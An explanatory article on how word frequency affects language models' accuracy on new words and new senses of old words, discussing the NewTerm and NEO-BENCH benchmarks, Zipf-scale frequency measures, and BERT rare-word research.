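# Word frequency and language-model accuracy on new words and new senses

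## What counts as a novel usage, and how word frequency is measured

Word frequency is the number of times a written form occurs in a body of text. People recognize common words faster than rare ones, and language models, the programs behind chatbots, usually handle common words more accurately too. A newly coined word is rare almost by definition, so one would expect a model to do badly on it. But old words also gain new senses, and some of those words are very common. *NewTerm* (Deng, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) tested models on terms that dictionaries had recently added. Accuracy generally rose with frequency, but on two of its three tasks models also did badly on the most frequent terms. Explaining that pattern requires considering both what a model learns from text and what a frequency count includes.

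### Learning words by predicting text

A language model reads text as tokens. A common word is often a single token, but a rarer word is often split into fragments. For example, *doomscrolling* might become *doom*, *scroll* and *ing*, though the split varies by model. The model stores an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, for each token in its vocabulary. Its layers then combine the embeddings of all the tokens in a passage to give each token a second, contextual embedding that depends on the tokens around it. The model uses these contextual embeddings to compute a probability for every token that could come next.

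Training compares those probabilities with the token that actually came next. The penalty is that token's surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, or $-\log_2 p$ in bits. A token given a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a token given a probability of 1/1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. The training procedure then slightly adjusts all the model's parameters, including the embeddings, in the direction that would have reduced the penalty. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprisal over a text. A perplexity of 8 means the model was about as uncertain as if it had been choosing among eight equally likely tokens at each step.

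This procedure pushes words with similar neighbors toward similar embeddings, without using definitions. Many of the same words follow *cat* and *dog* (*food*, *hair*, *slept*), so similar numbers work for both. Training pushes the two embeddings apart when the neighbors differ, as with *barked*, which often follows *dog* but rarely *cat*.

The idea that this might amount to learning meaning is older than the models. Harris (1954), in *Distributional Structure*, defined the distribution of a word, or of any other element of language, as the sum of its environments, meaning the other elements that occur around it, each in its position. He claimed that "difference of meaning correlates with difference of distribution", which linguists now call the distributional hypothesis. *Oculist* and *eye-doctor* occur in almost the same environments, however much text one collects, except in sentences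 that contrast the two titles. *Oculist* and *lawyer* share only some environments, and the amount by which their environments differ corresponds roughly to the amount by which their meanings do.

The slogan usually quoted with the distributional hypothesis, "You shall know a word by the company it keeps", comes from the British linguist J. R. Firth. In *A Synopsis of Linguistic Theory, 1930-1955*, Firth (1957) illustrated it with the word *ass*, which often appears in phrases like *you silly ass* and *don't be such an ass*. Likewise, part of the meaning of *cow* is that it regularly appears beside *milk*, while *lioness* does not. He called this habitual co-occurrence collocation. Researchers tend to cite Firth and Harris together, but Brunila and LaViolette (2022), in *What company do words keep?*, found that the two linguists' theories were rather different. Firth considered collocation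 only one "mode of meaning", and thought a full account also had to include the speakers, what they were doing and the objects around them. Harris considered only relations among linguistic elements, which is closer to what a model has when it trains on text alone.

Harris also wrote that a sample of text gives a rough idea of which words a word commonly occurs with, but "almost no indication of its rarer selection". He was talking about linguists' samples, but a training set is a sample too. A word that occurs five times in it has hardly any distribution to learn from, and the same is true of a meaning that accounts for five of a word's million occurrences.

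### Forms, senses and kinds of novelty

A word form is a string of letters, and a sense is one of the meanings that the string can carry. Harris did not expect forms and senses to correspond neatly, because sound change, borrowing and forgotten metaphors leave single forms with diverse meanings. He doubted that every word has a central meaning or even a coherent range of meanings. The number of senses a form has also depends partly on the dictionary writer's choice, which Firth thought arbitrary. The distinction is still hard to do without, because a model stores one embedding for a token however many senses the word has, and only the contextual embedding can vary with the sense.

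A neologism is a recently coined word or phrase, or a recent sense of an old one. The simplest case is a new form, such as *doomscrolling*, which means spending far too long reading bad news online. This example comes from NEO-BENCH, the benchmark introduced in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models with Neologisms* (Zheng, Ritter and Xu, 2024). New forms are seldom entirely new. Harris's example was *analyticity*, which speakers who already had *analytic*, *periodic* and *periodicity* could form along an existing pattern. A model can similarly infer part of the meaning of *doomscrolling* from *doom* and *scroll*. It has far fewer clues to the meaning of *Ziziphian*, a new word in NewTerm that means unable to see the goodness in others.

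A new phrase combines familiar words in an unfamiliar way. A *tall relative* is an influential patron, and a bar customer who asks for an *angel shot* is telling the bartender that they are not safe. The words are common but the phrases are rare, and the words' usual meanings are misleading.

A semantic neologism is an existing word form used in a new sense. For example, *ice* can now refer to a petrol or diesel car that occupies a charging space for electric cars (the initials stand for *internal combustion engine*). Readers cannot tell from the spelling that the sense is new. This is also the only kind of novel usage that can have a high frequency, because the count for *ice* includes every mention of frozen water.

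Deng and colleagues sort their terms this way. Zheng and colleagues instead put blends such as *doomscrolling* in one group and terms for new concepts, such as *long covid*, in another, so scores for "new words" on the two benchmarks cover different sets of terms.

### Zipf's law and the logarithmic scale

Zipf's law, named after the American linguist George Kingsley Zipf, states that in a long text the second most common word occurs about half as often as the most common, the third about a third as often, and the word at rank $r$ about $1/r$ as often. In the Brown Corpus, a collection of about a million words of American English from 1961, *the* occurs 69,971 times, *of* 36,411 times and *and* 28,852 times. The law predicts 34,986 for *of* and 23,324 for *and*, so it is only approximate even for the most common words. It also predicts about 70 occurrences for the 1,000th word and about 7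 for the 10,000th. Among the rarest words, frequency falls even faster than this, as *Zipf’s, Heaps’ and Taylor’s Laws are Determined by the Expansion* notes.

Most of the vocabulary is therefore rare. In *SUBTLEX-UK*, Van Heuven, Mandera and colleagues (2014) counted words in three years of BBC subtitles and found that about 80% of the distinct words occurred less than once per million words. On a linear scale, those words would all be close to zero, where differences in frequency matter most. Nearly half of the advantage that frequency gives human readers in recognizing a word arises below one occurrence per million, and very little arises above ten per million.

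Logarithms suit word frequency because ratios matter more than differences. *Updating the German Psycholinguistic Word Toolbox with AI-Generated Estimates* justifies using them on the grounds that going from one occurrence to two has the same impact as going from 100 to 200. A logarithm turns these equal ratios into equal steps. Van Heuven and colleagues proposed a convenient version, the Zipf scale, which is the base-10 logarithm of a word's frequency per billion words. One step up the scale is a tenfold increase in frequency.

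Another reason to use logarithms when studying models is that surprisal is itself a logarithm. For a model that used only word frequencies, surprisal would rise by about 3.3 bits with every tenfold drop in frequency. The last column of the table gives the total surprisal. Real models also use context and do much better on most words.

| Zipf value | Frequency | Examples from British subtitles | Surprisal from frequency alone |
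|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 million | harelip, proofread | 26.6 bits |
| 2 | 1 in 10 million | neckwear, sunshade | 23.3 bits |
| 3 | 1 in 1 million | dumpling, perpetrator | 19.9 bits |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 | muffin, fantasy | 16.6 bits |
| 5 | 1 in 10,000 | bedroom, drive | 13.3 bits |
| 6 | 1 in 1,000 | day, great | 10.0 bits |
| 7 | 1 in 100 | and, the | 6.6 bits |

### Where the counts come from

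Deng and colleagues called a term "New" if an exact-match Google search returned fewer than ten results from before the period in which they collected their terms. This method works for any string, including phrases, within days of its first use. But it counts pages, so a page that uses a word forty times counts once. A rate per million words can't be computed either, because the total number of words is unknown. Some of the pages may also postdate a given model's knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. Search counts are probably good enough to sort terms into broad bands, as Deng and colleagues did, but not for much finer work.

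A reference corpus is a fixed collection of text of known size and make-up. The British National Corpus has 100 million words from the early 1990s, and van Heuven and colleagues' subtitles come to 201.7 million. Knowing the size makes it possible to compute proper rates, but these depend on what counts as a word. Nearly a quarter of the distinct words in the subtitles contained a hyphen, and splitting them noticeably improved the match with human reading times. Where the text comes from also matters, since *pants* and *biscuits* mean different things in Britain and America, and so does its date. The Corpus of Contemporary American English has more than a billion words, but according to *The Tool for Automatic Analysis of Decoding Ambiguity (TAADA)* it covers 1990 to 2019, so it leaves out the vocabulary of the pandemic.

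A word that never appears in a corpus has no finite Zipf value, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. The usual fix is to add one to every count. An unseen word then gets a Zipf value of 0.70 in the full subtitle corpus and 2.23 in the 5.8 million words from programs for preschoolers. A low value can therefore reflect a small corpus as much as a rare word.

The most direct measure of a word's frequency would be a count in the model's own training data. Few developers release that data, so researchers can make such counts for only a handful of open models and must use proxies for the rest. Duplicated text also inflates raw counts. If the data contains a thousand copies of a news story, a word that appears once in the story is counted a thousand times.

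A deeper defect of all three methods is that they count word forms without separating their senses. In a billion-word corpus, an old word might occur 100,000 times, 200 of them in a new sense, while a newly coined word occurs 200 times. The corpus then contains 200 examples of each new meaning, but the old word has a Zipf value of 5 and the coinage a value of 2.3. The count leaves out the sense share, the fraction of a word's occurrences that carry a given sense, which is 0.2% for the old word's new sense.

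Counting by part of speech, which van Heuven and colleagues also did, helps a little. NewTerm includes *doctor* as a verb meaning to injure a person or animal fatally. A part-of-speech count would separate this verb from the noun, but not from the verb in *doctoring* a document. The problem is also worst for the most frequent words, because they tend to have more meanings. Zipf proposed this relationship as a second law, and Català, Baixeries and colleagues (2021) confirmed it for Catalan in *Zipf’s laws of meaning in Catalan*.

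### Test formats

In definition generation, the tester asks a question such as "What is doomscrolling?" and compares the answer with a reference definition. Zheng and colleagues used GPT-4 to make the comparison. One model defined *stablecoin* correctly but wrongly described an *angel shot* as a cocktail of whiskey and cream. A correct answer is fairly strong evidence that the model knows the word, because the question gives no context, although a model may be able to work out the meaning of a transparent word from its parts. A wrong answer is harder to interpret when the word is old and only the sense is new. A model that answers "What is ice?" with "frozen water" has correctly given the dominant sense, the one with the largest share of the word's occurrences, since the question doesn't specify which sense is meant.

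A cloze test gives the context and removes the word. In one item from Zheng and colleagues, the passage says that a website has lost its actual reporting, so there is no point in staying on the app. The options are *misinformation*, *surfing*, *doomscrolling*, *lying*, *gaming* and *anti-productivity*. A model can answer correctly by loosely associating *doomscrolling* with apps or by eliminating other options. It can also answer incorrectly even if it has learned the word well, because *anti-productivity* is a deliberate distractor that also fits the gap.

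A third format gives the model a word and a definition and has it choose the sentence that uses the word in that sense. For *ice*, the choice might be between "Two pickups had iced the only charger" and "The charger was covered in ice". Success shows that the model can match a stated meaning to a use, but not that it already knew the meaning. If the wrong sentences were about skating rinks, the model could choose correctly from the word *charger* alone. NewTerm includes a harder version, in which the model receives no definition and judges whether a sentence containing the term is plausible, though random guessing is right half the time. ChatGPT failed one such item by taking a *tall relative* to be a relative of great height.

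Perplexity can also serve as a test. Zheng and colleagues filled the gap in each passage with the neologism, the distractor, and each of 5,000 common words in turn, then ranked the results by perplexity. The ranking measures how well a word fits the model's predictions, but not necessarily whether the model understands its meaning. A common word can rank well because of its old senses.

A model that handles a new word correctly in one test format may still fail on it in another. Zheng and colleagues selected 64 neologisms for which GPT-4, a 2023 model, chose the right word in a cloze test, wrote a correct definition and judged the reference definition correct. When GPT-4 translated sentences containing those words into Chinese, 53% of its translations were good.

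## The NewTerm result: accuracy rises with frequency, except among the commonest words

Deng and colleagues built NewTerm to measure how well models handle recent vocabulary. Such a benchmark goes out of date once developers train models on newer text, so the team automated almost every step and planned a new edition each year. They took the terms from dictionary update pages and had GPT-4 write the questions. Both decisions affect how much we can learn from their result for frequent words.

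### Choosing the terms

Deng and colleagues collected the terms from the Cambridge, Collins and Oxford online dictionaries. They gathered about 4,200 terms listed between January 2022 and March 2023 for NewTerm 2022, and about 2,900 listed in the following twelve months for NewTerm 2023. They then deliberately selected 300 hard terms from each list.

NewTerm measures a term's frequency by counting Google results. It also measures "deducing difficulty", which is how hard it is to guess a term's meaning from its spelling. To do this, it asks GPT-4 to deduce each term's meaning in one sentence, then compares the guess with the dictionary definition using Sentence-BERT, a model that turns a sentence into an embedding. The less similar the two embeddings, the harder the term's meaning is to deduce. For the 2022 terms, NewTerm uses a version of GPT-4 with a knowledge cutoff of September 2021, so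 the model's training data could not include anything coined after that.

The selected terms are divided equally among new words, new phrases, and old words with new meanings. The new words and new phrases are those with the lowest frequency and the highest deducing difficulty. Deng and colleagues identified old words with new meanings as the words with the highest frequency and the highest deducing difficulty. They left out old phrases with new meanings because there were so few candidates. Phrases in the top quarter on both measures made up only 1.66% of all the terms, compared with 12.75% for words.

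The label "old word with a new meaning" is therefore inferred from a high count of web pages containing the string and a large difference between GPT-4's guess at its meaning and the dictionary definition. This is a reasonable way to find words like *doctor* (in the sense of injuring fatally) automatically, but it doesn't show when the meaning arose.

### Three tasks

GPT-4 received each term's definition and wrote sentences using the term. It also produced synonyms, antonyms, partial synonyms and guesses based on the spelling. These related terms serve as the wrong answers, which makes them close to the right one.

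In COMA (Choice of Multiple Alternatives), the model chooses the most plausible cause or effect of a statement. In one item, several people have started complaining about their new *Juggers*, defined as "When the sleeves of a shirt are uncomfortably short", and the model has to choose the reason. The right answer is that a trend for body-hugging shirts has left people with shorter sleeves than they wanted. The wrong answers attribute the complaints to poor materials, unclear product dimensions, or faded colors and misleading sizes on a website. ChatGPT chose an answer that fitted only the online-shopping part of the question. The item is somewhat flawed, since unclear dimensions could also leave someone with short sleeves, and the definition describes a situation while the statement treats Juggers as a product.

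COST (Choice of Similar Terms) is a cloze test. One item describes something that "flawlessly recites poetry without grasping the underlying emotions", and the options are *stochastic parrot*, *aware person*, *probabilistic repeater* and *stocky patriot*. The answer is *stochastic parrot*, a term for a language model that produces natural-sounding text without understanding it. Llama-2-Chat 70B, an open model from Meta, chose *probabilistic repeater*. When asked what a stochastic parrot was, it described a bird that behaves unpredictably. Its successor, Llama-3-Instruct 70B, got the item right. In some COST questions the right answer is one of the related terms, so a model can't score well by always choosing the strange-looking option.

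In CSJ (Common Sense Judgement), the model reads one sentence and judges whether it makes sense. For example, one sentence describes businesses that adopt *superclouds* to integrate services from different providers. It makes sense, because a supercloud is a computing system that gives access to several providers' services, but Llama-2 rejected it and guessed that the word meant a huge weather cloud. GPT-4 also rewrote some sentences to misuse the term, and the model should reject those.

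GPT-4 then answered its own questions with the definition provided, and Deng and colleagues discarded any question for which it failed to pick the intended answer. For each term and task, they kept the question with the higher perplexity according to a small Llama model, because they expected it to be harder. This left 900 questions for each year. Three human annotators checked them and rejected about a fifth, leaving 744 questions for 2022 and 715 for 2023.

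### Scores with and without the definition

Each of 15 models answered every question twice, once with no help and once with the term's definition in the prompt. The table gives average accuracy over the three tasks, in percent. Random guessing would score about 33%, because two tasks have four options and the third has two.

| Model | 2022 terms, no definition | 2022 terms, definition | 2023 terms, no definition | 2023 terms, definition |
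|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat 7B | 39.3 | 58.7 | 49.9 | 64.5 |
| Llama-3-Instruct 70B | 63.6 | 96.1 | 68.0 | 95.8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66.0 | 93.6 | 70.5 | 93.5 |
| GPT-3.5 (June 2023) | 58.6 | 87.7 | 69.2 | 89.8 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 66.6 | 98.9 | 76.1 | 98.7 |
| GPT-4 (January 2024) | 69.2 | 98.1 | 75.8 | 96.6 |
| Average of all 15 models | 57.7 | 87.1 | 66.2 | 88.0 |

Over both years, giving models the definition raised their accuracy by 25.63 percentage points on average. With it, the stronger models answered nearly everything correctly, so most of their errors without it came from not knowing the terms rather than from the reasoning the tasks require. Larger models were better at the tasks in general, but lacking the definition lowered their accuracy about as much as it did for small models (26.94 points against 25.13).

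GPT-4's near-perfect score with definitions in the table is partly built in, because the June 2023 version of GPT-4 wrote the questions and filtered out those it got wrong. To check how much this mattered, Deng and colleagues rebuilt the 2022 benchmark with Anthropic's Claude 2.1 as the question writer. On that version, a somewhat different set of 15 models averaged 50.9% without definitions and 74.8% with them, and GPT-4's score with definitions fell to 94.6%. Definitions still raised the average by almost 24 points, so the gain does not depend on GPT-4 having written the questions.

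The 25-point gap is also an estimate for hard terms, because GPT-4 had failed to guess the meanings of the selected terms and the perplexity filter favored difficult questions. The gap for an ordinary new dictionary entry is probably smaller.

For an old word, the definition both supplies a meaning the model may not know and indicates which of the word's meanings the question is about. A model that had learned the rare sense of *doctor* but read the word as "physician" by default would gain as much from the definition as a model that had never seen the rare sense, so we can't use the gap to tell them apart.

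Without definitions, models scored 8.51 points higher on the 2023 terms than on the 2022 terms, although the 2023 terms reached the dictionaries later. Even the June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose cutoff came before both lists, scored almost ten points higher on the 2023 terms. Deng and colleagues concluded that more recent terms are not necessarily harder.

Newer training data helped with some terms. Deng and colleagues compared the guesses of older and newer models from the same developer, and counted a term as learned if the newer model's guess was clearly closer to the definition. By this rough method, the Llama, Claude and GPT families learned 38, 36 and 67 of the 2022 terms, respectively, and 25, 25 and 44 of the 2023 terms. Accuracy on the learned 2022 terms rose by 10.70 points between model versions, compared with 5.37 for the rest. The three families mostly learned different terms,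 so a term's presence in a dictionary before the cutoff did not guarantee that a given model would learn it.

### The frequency bands

The 600 selected terms were chosen from the extremes of the frequency range, so they can't show how accuracy changes along it. Deng and colleagues therefore built a second, much larger set from 1,200 terms drawn at random from the 2022 list. GPT-4 wrote several questions per term, and they kept both the easy and the hard ones. This gave roughly 20,000 questions, with about 6,600 for COMA, 6,200 for COST and 7,100 for CSJ. No human checked them. They then tested ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5 at the time.

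NewTerm sorted its 1,200 terms into four frequency bands. It put terms with fewer than ten search results in the "New" band and divided the rest evenly into "Rare", "Moderate" and "Frequent". It also sorted them by how difficult they were to deduce, from "Fully" deduced to "Not" deduced, and separated words from phrases.

Accuracy rose with frequency overall, but in COMA and COST the models also tended to do poorly on the Frequent terms. Deng and colleagues interpreted this as a sign that models sometimes struggle with new meanings of frequent words. They plotted the band scores in a bar chart but gave no figure for the drop in the text. Accuracy fell as deducing difficulty (how hard a term is to guess from its spelling) rose, with no similar exception. ChatGPT also did consistently better on phrases than on words.

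That is a plausible interpretation, but the analysis supports it only indirectly. "Frequent" here means the top third of the terms with at least ten search results, all of which had just entered a dictionary. Some are old words with a newly recorded sense, such as *doctor*. Others are expressions that were already familiar before the dictionary added them, and a model should do well on those. If the band mixes the two, the familiar expressions raise the average, which then understates how badly ChatGPT did on the old words with new senses.

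Crossing the two measures would test whether new senses cause the drop. If they do, the drop should appear among Frequent terms that GPT-4 could not guess but not among those it could. Deng and colleagues had the data for this but reported each measure separately.

The search counts are a bigger problem because they cover the whole word, not each sense. Nearly all the pages that contain *doctor* are about physicians, so the word is in the Frequent band even if its new sense appears on only a few dozen pages. Counted by sense, it might belong in the Rare band or even the New one, and its low accuracy would then fit the pattern of rarer terms scoring worse. The established sense might also interfere with the model's understanding of the new one. The bands can't separate these explanations because they contain no sense counts and no comparison between an old word and a new word whose meanings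 are equally rare.

The questions in this band may also be worse. When annotators checked the main benchmark, Deng and colleagues attributed about half of the rejections to GPT-4 misunderstanding the term and writing a meaningless question or marking a wrong answer as right. This seems likely to happen more often with a word like *doctor*, because GPT-4 can use the ordinary meaning by mistake. Nobody removed such questions from the set of 20,000. Even a well-made question can be unfair. If a COST question described a hunter's shot that fatally injures a deer, with *doctor* as the right answer and *maim* as a wrong one, most fluent English speakers would choose *maim*.

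CSJ did not show the drop, and Deng and colleagues don't explain why. The format may be one reason. A model that reads *doctor* as "give medical treatment" will wrongly reject a sentence in which a bullet doctors a deer, but it will probably also reject many of the sentences that GPT-4 made illogical on purpose, which is the right answer. In the four-option tasks, a model that relies on the old meaning doesn't gain points this way.

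These results come from one 2023 model, and Deng and colleagues did not report accuracy by frequency band for the stronger models in their main table. They have since released NewTerm 2024, which covers April 2024 to March 2025, and a version in ten other languages, including German and Catalan. Their repository page for these editions describes a method for fine-tuning models on synthetic sentences containing the new terms, but gives no new scores by frequency.

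### The 135 errors

Deng and colleagues sampled 135 of ChatGPT's failures on the 2022 terms, 15 from each of the nine combinations of term type and task, and sorted them into three kinds. Sometimes ChatGPT ignored the term and answered from the rest of the question, as with *Juggers*. Sometimes it misunderstood the term, as with *tall relative*. Sometimes it avoided the term and chose an older word that did not fit. In a COST item for *Ziziphian*, it chose *blind*, which was ungrammatical in that sentence.

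The kind of error depended heavily on the task. Ignoring the term was more common in COMA, where the wrong answers usually make sense if you ignore the new term. Misunderstanding it was more common in CSJ, because the model has to judge the whole sentence, though it sometimes seemed to treat the term as a spelling mistake. In almost all the sampled COST failures, ChatGPT chose an older word when the new term was correct, and in only one did it choose the new term when an older word was correct.

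The type of term also mattered. ChatGPT tended to ignore new words and to misunderstand new phrases, whose familiar parts suggest a meaning. Old words with new meanings fell in between, which is a little surprising. An old word already has a complete, well-learned meaning, so one might expect ChatGPT to misunderstand it more often than ignore it.

The categories may be part of the explanation. The prompts asked for an answer without an explanation, so the sorting depended on guessing the reason for each error from the wrong option ChatGPT chose. If ChatGPT reads *doctor* as "physician" and then picks an answer that suits the rest of the sentence, it has misunderstood the word, but the choice looks the same as if it had ignored the word. Because of the equal sampling, the totals for the three kinds of error also reflect the design of the sample, not how often each kind occurs.

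### Old entries among the new terms

A term can be new to a dictionary without being new to the language, especially in the Oxford English Dictionary (OED), which covers more than a thousand years of English. Its updates include whatever its editors have researched and not previously covered. In *When I Use a Word . . . New medical words in the OED*, Aronson (2021) counted 675 main items in the June 2021 update. Only 196 were words completely new to the dictionary, and 270 were new senses of old words. In an earlier column, Aronson (2021) had plotted the first recorded uses of one update's new entries and found them spread over the centuries since 1100.

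The March 2022 update, which falls inside the period of NewTerm 2022, also included old words. According to *The Latest Update to the OED* (2022), the additions ran from *absolute threshold*, in use since 1892, to *ydraw*, a verb obsolete since the fifteenth century. Price (2022), in *Nearly 700 Words, Senses, and Phrases Included in Oxford English Dictionary*, reproduced a note on another addition, *to stand on the shoulders of giants*, which dates from the early seventeenth century. More recent updates also include old terms. Oxford University Press' *What's new in the Oxford English Dictionary?* (2026) lists *four-legged friend* among the new entries, with a first quotation from 1778. The OED can also take years to add recent words. It added *doomscrolling* only in March 2026 (Oxford University Press, *10 highlights from the March 2026 Oxford English Dictionary update*, 2026), two years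 after Zheng and colleagues used it in their benchmark.

NewTerm defines *wokely* as an adjective meaning "Of little worth; poor, mean, paltry". It is almost certainly the same word as the Old English adjective *wác-líc*, from about a thousand years earlier, which Bosworth Toller's Anglo-Saxon Dictionary defines as "Poor, mean, of little dignity or worth, paltry". *Wokely* is also a modern slang adverb, which *"wokely" meaning in English* (2024), an extract from Wiktionary, defines as "In a woke manner", so a search for the string counts both words.

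Deng and colleagues used *wokely* as a case study of how Llama-3-Instruct 70B's performance can vary across tasks. In COMA, reviewers describe a book's cover as wokely, and the model correctly chose the effect that the book struggled to attract attention. The other three options were all favorable to the book, so the model could have found the answer by picking the odd one out. In COST, the model had to fill the blank in a sentence about flea market goods that appear distinctly ___, making it hard to find a satisfying purchase. It chose *worthy*, the only ordinary modern word among the options, although that makes the sentence nonsensical. In CSJ, the model rejected a sentence in which someone's contributions "were considered wokely, barely making any impact". This counts as an error in the benchmark, but an educated English speaker today would surely reject the sentence too.

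The case of *doctor* is less certain. The OED revised the entry in its March 2022 update, and according to Jenkins Law Library it runs from an obsolete sense, "a teacher", through the medical one to *spin doctor*. The fatal sense may well have entered NewTerm's list through that revision, in which case it could be of any age or belong to one region. NewTerm's data files give each term's meaning and type, but not its date of first use or its region. The sample of the raw list in NewTerm's repository starts with *ADA*, the abbreviation of a 1990 American law, followed by *ae*, a word for "yes" in Māori contexts.

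The other two dictionaries were Cambridge and Collins. Cambridge Dictionary's *New words* blog collects recent coinages from the press, such as *Brotox*, a joke name for Botox for men. For Collins, Deng and colleagues used a page of the latest submissions from the public. Anyone can suggest a word there, and most suggestions are rejected. Adweek's *Guess Which Tech Words Are Now In the Collins Dictionary?* reported that the editors once cut more than 4,400 submissions to 86. Some submissions are probably used by hardly anyone except the person who sent them in, and *Juggers* seems to be one of these, so a model that doesn't know such a word isn't out of date.

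These old, regional and private entries weaken NewTerm as a measure of how well models keep up with change. A later knowledge cutoff won't help a model much with *ydraw*. Such entries may also help explain why the 2023 terms were easier than the 2022 terms, since the mix of entries could have differed between the two years. Deng and colleagues warn that the collected terms vary in number and distribution from year to year, which makes such comparisons hard.

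The frequency result is less vulnerable, because it depends on how often a word appears in a given sense in the model's training data. A sense that died out in the Middle Ages may be as rare there as one coined last week. An obscure old meaning of *doctor* is therefore still new to the model, and the drop in accuracy among Frequent terms can still be a real failure on rare senses of common words, even if it has nothing to do with recent change in English.

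## How well frequency predicts accuracy on established words

Words whose meanings have not changed isolate the effect of frequency better than NewTerm's mixed Frequent band. On these words, frequency has a large effect on accuracy when the test depends on the meaning of a particular word, but a small effect when it only requires recognizing, say, a plural noun.

### What repeated exposure does

Each small training update to a word's embedding, and to the later layers that use it, reflects one context, and many details of that context have little to do with the word's meaning. A sentence about a kumquat rolling under a sofa would make *kumquat* a little more like *ball* or *coin*, and it takes many sentences about peeling, eating and growing kumquats for such accidents to cancel out. If the updates behaved like independent noisy measurements, the error would shrink with the square root of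 their number, so a word seen 10,000 times would have a tenth of the error of a word seen 100 times. Training is messier than that, but this rough picture explains why accuracy tends to follow the logarithm of frequency.

Common words also account for most of the training loss, the summed surprisal that training tries to reduce. Kim (2025), in *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training*, trained small models on educational web pages and found that the 2,500 most common words made up about 75% of the text and about 75% of the total loss. In one model with 85 million parameters, surprisal averaged 5.5 bits for those words and 14.7 bits for the 20,000 rarest. Giving the model a larger vocabulary of tokens lowered average surprisal by about 0.15 bits for common words and raised it by 2.3 bits for rare words. Overall perplexity still improved, so a model can get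 better on average while getting worse at rare words. Larger models predict both common and rare words better. With the same training data and the smallest vocabulary, average surprisal for rare words was 14.0 bits in a model five times the size, down from 16.1.

But surprisal reflects how often people use a word as well as how well a model has learned it. Even a perfect model would find *kumquat* harder to predict than *fruit*, because people write it less often. A fairer test compares a correct sentence with one that misuses an equally rare word. Algayres, Saint-James and colleagues (2025) built such a test, *LongTail-Swap*, for models trained on public collections of 10 million or 100 million words, so they could count exactly how often each model had seen each word. They had a much larger model write a sentence for each word, then paired words of similar frequency and swapped them, which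 turns "The cat is sleeping on the mat" into "The boat is sleeping on the mat". A model passes if it gives the correct sentences a higher probability than the swapped ones, and guessing would be right half the time.

Across eight model designs trained on 10 million words, accuracy on these meaning swaps was 32 points lower for words seen once than for words seen at least 512 times. With 100 million training words, the gap was 29 points. When the swap broke only the agreement between, for example, a subject and its verb, the gaps were 13 and 8 points, respectively. Accuracy on words seen once was still well above chance. Algayres and colleagues suggest that the models may have used the meanings of the word's fragments, or that a single adjustment may be enough to learn something useful.

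On the rarest words, models trained on 100 million words did better than those trained on 10 million, even when both had seen a word equally often. A likely reason is that a model learns more from a sentence containing *kumquat* if it already understands the rest of the sentence. Putting one training sentence that contained the tested word before the test sentence raised accuracy by about 5 points on average for words seen fewer than eight times, but usually lowered it for more common words.

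### Repairing BERT's rare words

BERT, which Google released in 2018, learned by filling in masked words, so it is easy to test with unfinished sentences. Its top answers for "A lime is a ___" included *lemon* and *fruit*. For "A kumquat is a ___", they were *noun*, *horse* and *dog*.

*Rare Words* (Schick, 2020) introduced WNLaMPro (WordNet Language Model Probing), a benchmark that tests language models on words of different frequencies. It uses WordNet, a database of relations between English words, to find acceptable answers. Its items ask for a word's opposite, its broader category, a related member of the same category (such as *pizza* for *samosa*), or the correct spelling of a garbled word. Rare words occur fewer than 10 times in a Wikipedia corpus of just under a billion words, medium words 10 to 99 times, and frequent words at least 100 times. BERT trained on more than three times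 as much text, so it had probably seen most of the words more often than they occur in that corpus.

The score is the mean reciprocal rank. An item scores 1 if the model's first acceptable answer is its top guess, 1/2 if it is the second, and 1/10 if it is the tenth. The table gives the averages for the smaller version of BERT, with and without a repair called attentive mimicking.

| Relation | Rare: BERT | Rare: repaired | Medium: BERT | Medium: repaired | Frequent: BERT | Frequent: repaired |
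|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broader category | 0.276 | 0.300 | 0.327 | 0.343 | 0.416 | 0.377 |
| Same category | 0.147 | 0.213 | 0.177 | 0.213 | 0.294 | 0.262 |
| Opposite | 0.149 | 0.449 | 0.089 | 0.511 | 0.390 | 0.482 |
| Correct spelling | 0.020 | 0.254 | – | – | – | – |

Without the repair, BERT scored highest on frequent words for every relation. The dip for medium-frequency words on opposites probably means little, because the rare and medium bands together have only about a hundred such words. On the same-category items, the best acceptable answer for a word with up to 256 occurrences most often ranked between 64th and 128th. For words with more than 256 occurrences, it ranked in the top 16 more than half the time.

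A correlation like this could have other causes. Rare words might name more obscure things, for example, and a model might find those hard however often it read about them. The repair helps to settle this, because it changes only the word's embedding. Attentive mimicking trains a small separate model on words with at least 100 occurrences, whose embeddings are presumably good. For each one, it combines an embedding of the spelling with an embedding of the contexts in which the word occurs:

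$$v = \alpha\, A\, v_{\text{context}} + (1-\alpha)\, v_{\text{form}}$$

$A$ is a learned matrix, and the number $\alpha$ sets how much weight the contexts get. Training adjusts the small model so that $v$ comes as close as possible to the embedding BERT already has for the word. The trained model can then produce an embedding for a word like *kumquat* from the few sentences that mention it. Because BERT splits many words into fragments, Schick first had to search for a single embedding that would affect the surrounding words as the fragments did.

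The repair raised every score for rare words but lowered BERT's scores for frequent words on the two category relations. This fits the exposure explanation, since the small model's imitation was worse than BERT's own embedding when that embedding had been adjusted thousands of times.

*BERTRAM* (Schick and Schütze, 2019) is a stronger version of attentive mimicking. It uses BERT itself to read the contexts in order, whereas attentive mimicking only averages the embeddings of the words in each context. On WNLaMPro it raised the score from 0.112 to 0.269 for rare words and from 0.234 to 0.367 for medium-frequency words. Schick and Schütze also took texts that BERT had classified correctly and replaced the words its answers depended on with rare synonyms (*washables* for *laundry*, *fantabulous* for *excellent*) or misspellings. BERT's accuracy fell to 50.5% on judging whether one sentence follows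 from another, 56.5% on news topics and 49.3% on sorting encyclopedia entries by type. Rare words would usually cause smaller drops, because this test replaced only words that BERT's answers depended on.

Inserting the BERTRAM embedding next to the original word raised the three scores to 56.4%, 62.9% and 65.7%. When BERTRAM could also read the unlabeled test texts, which added at most three contexts for most of the rare words, the encyclopedia score rose to 74.2% but the news score fell slightly. The extra texts came from the same subject area as the questions, so some of the gain may come from their topic rather than the additional exposure.

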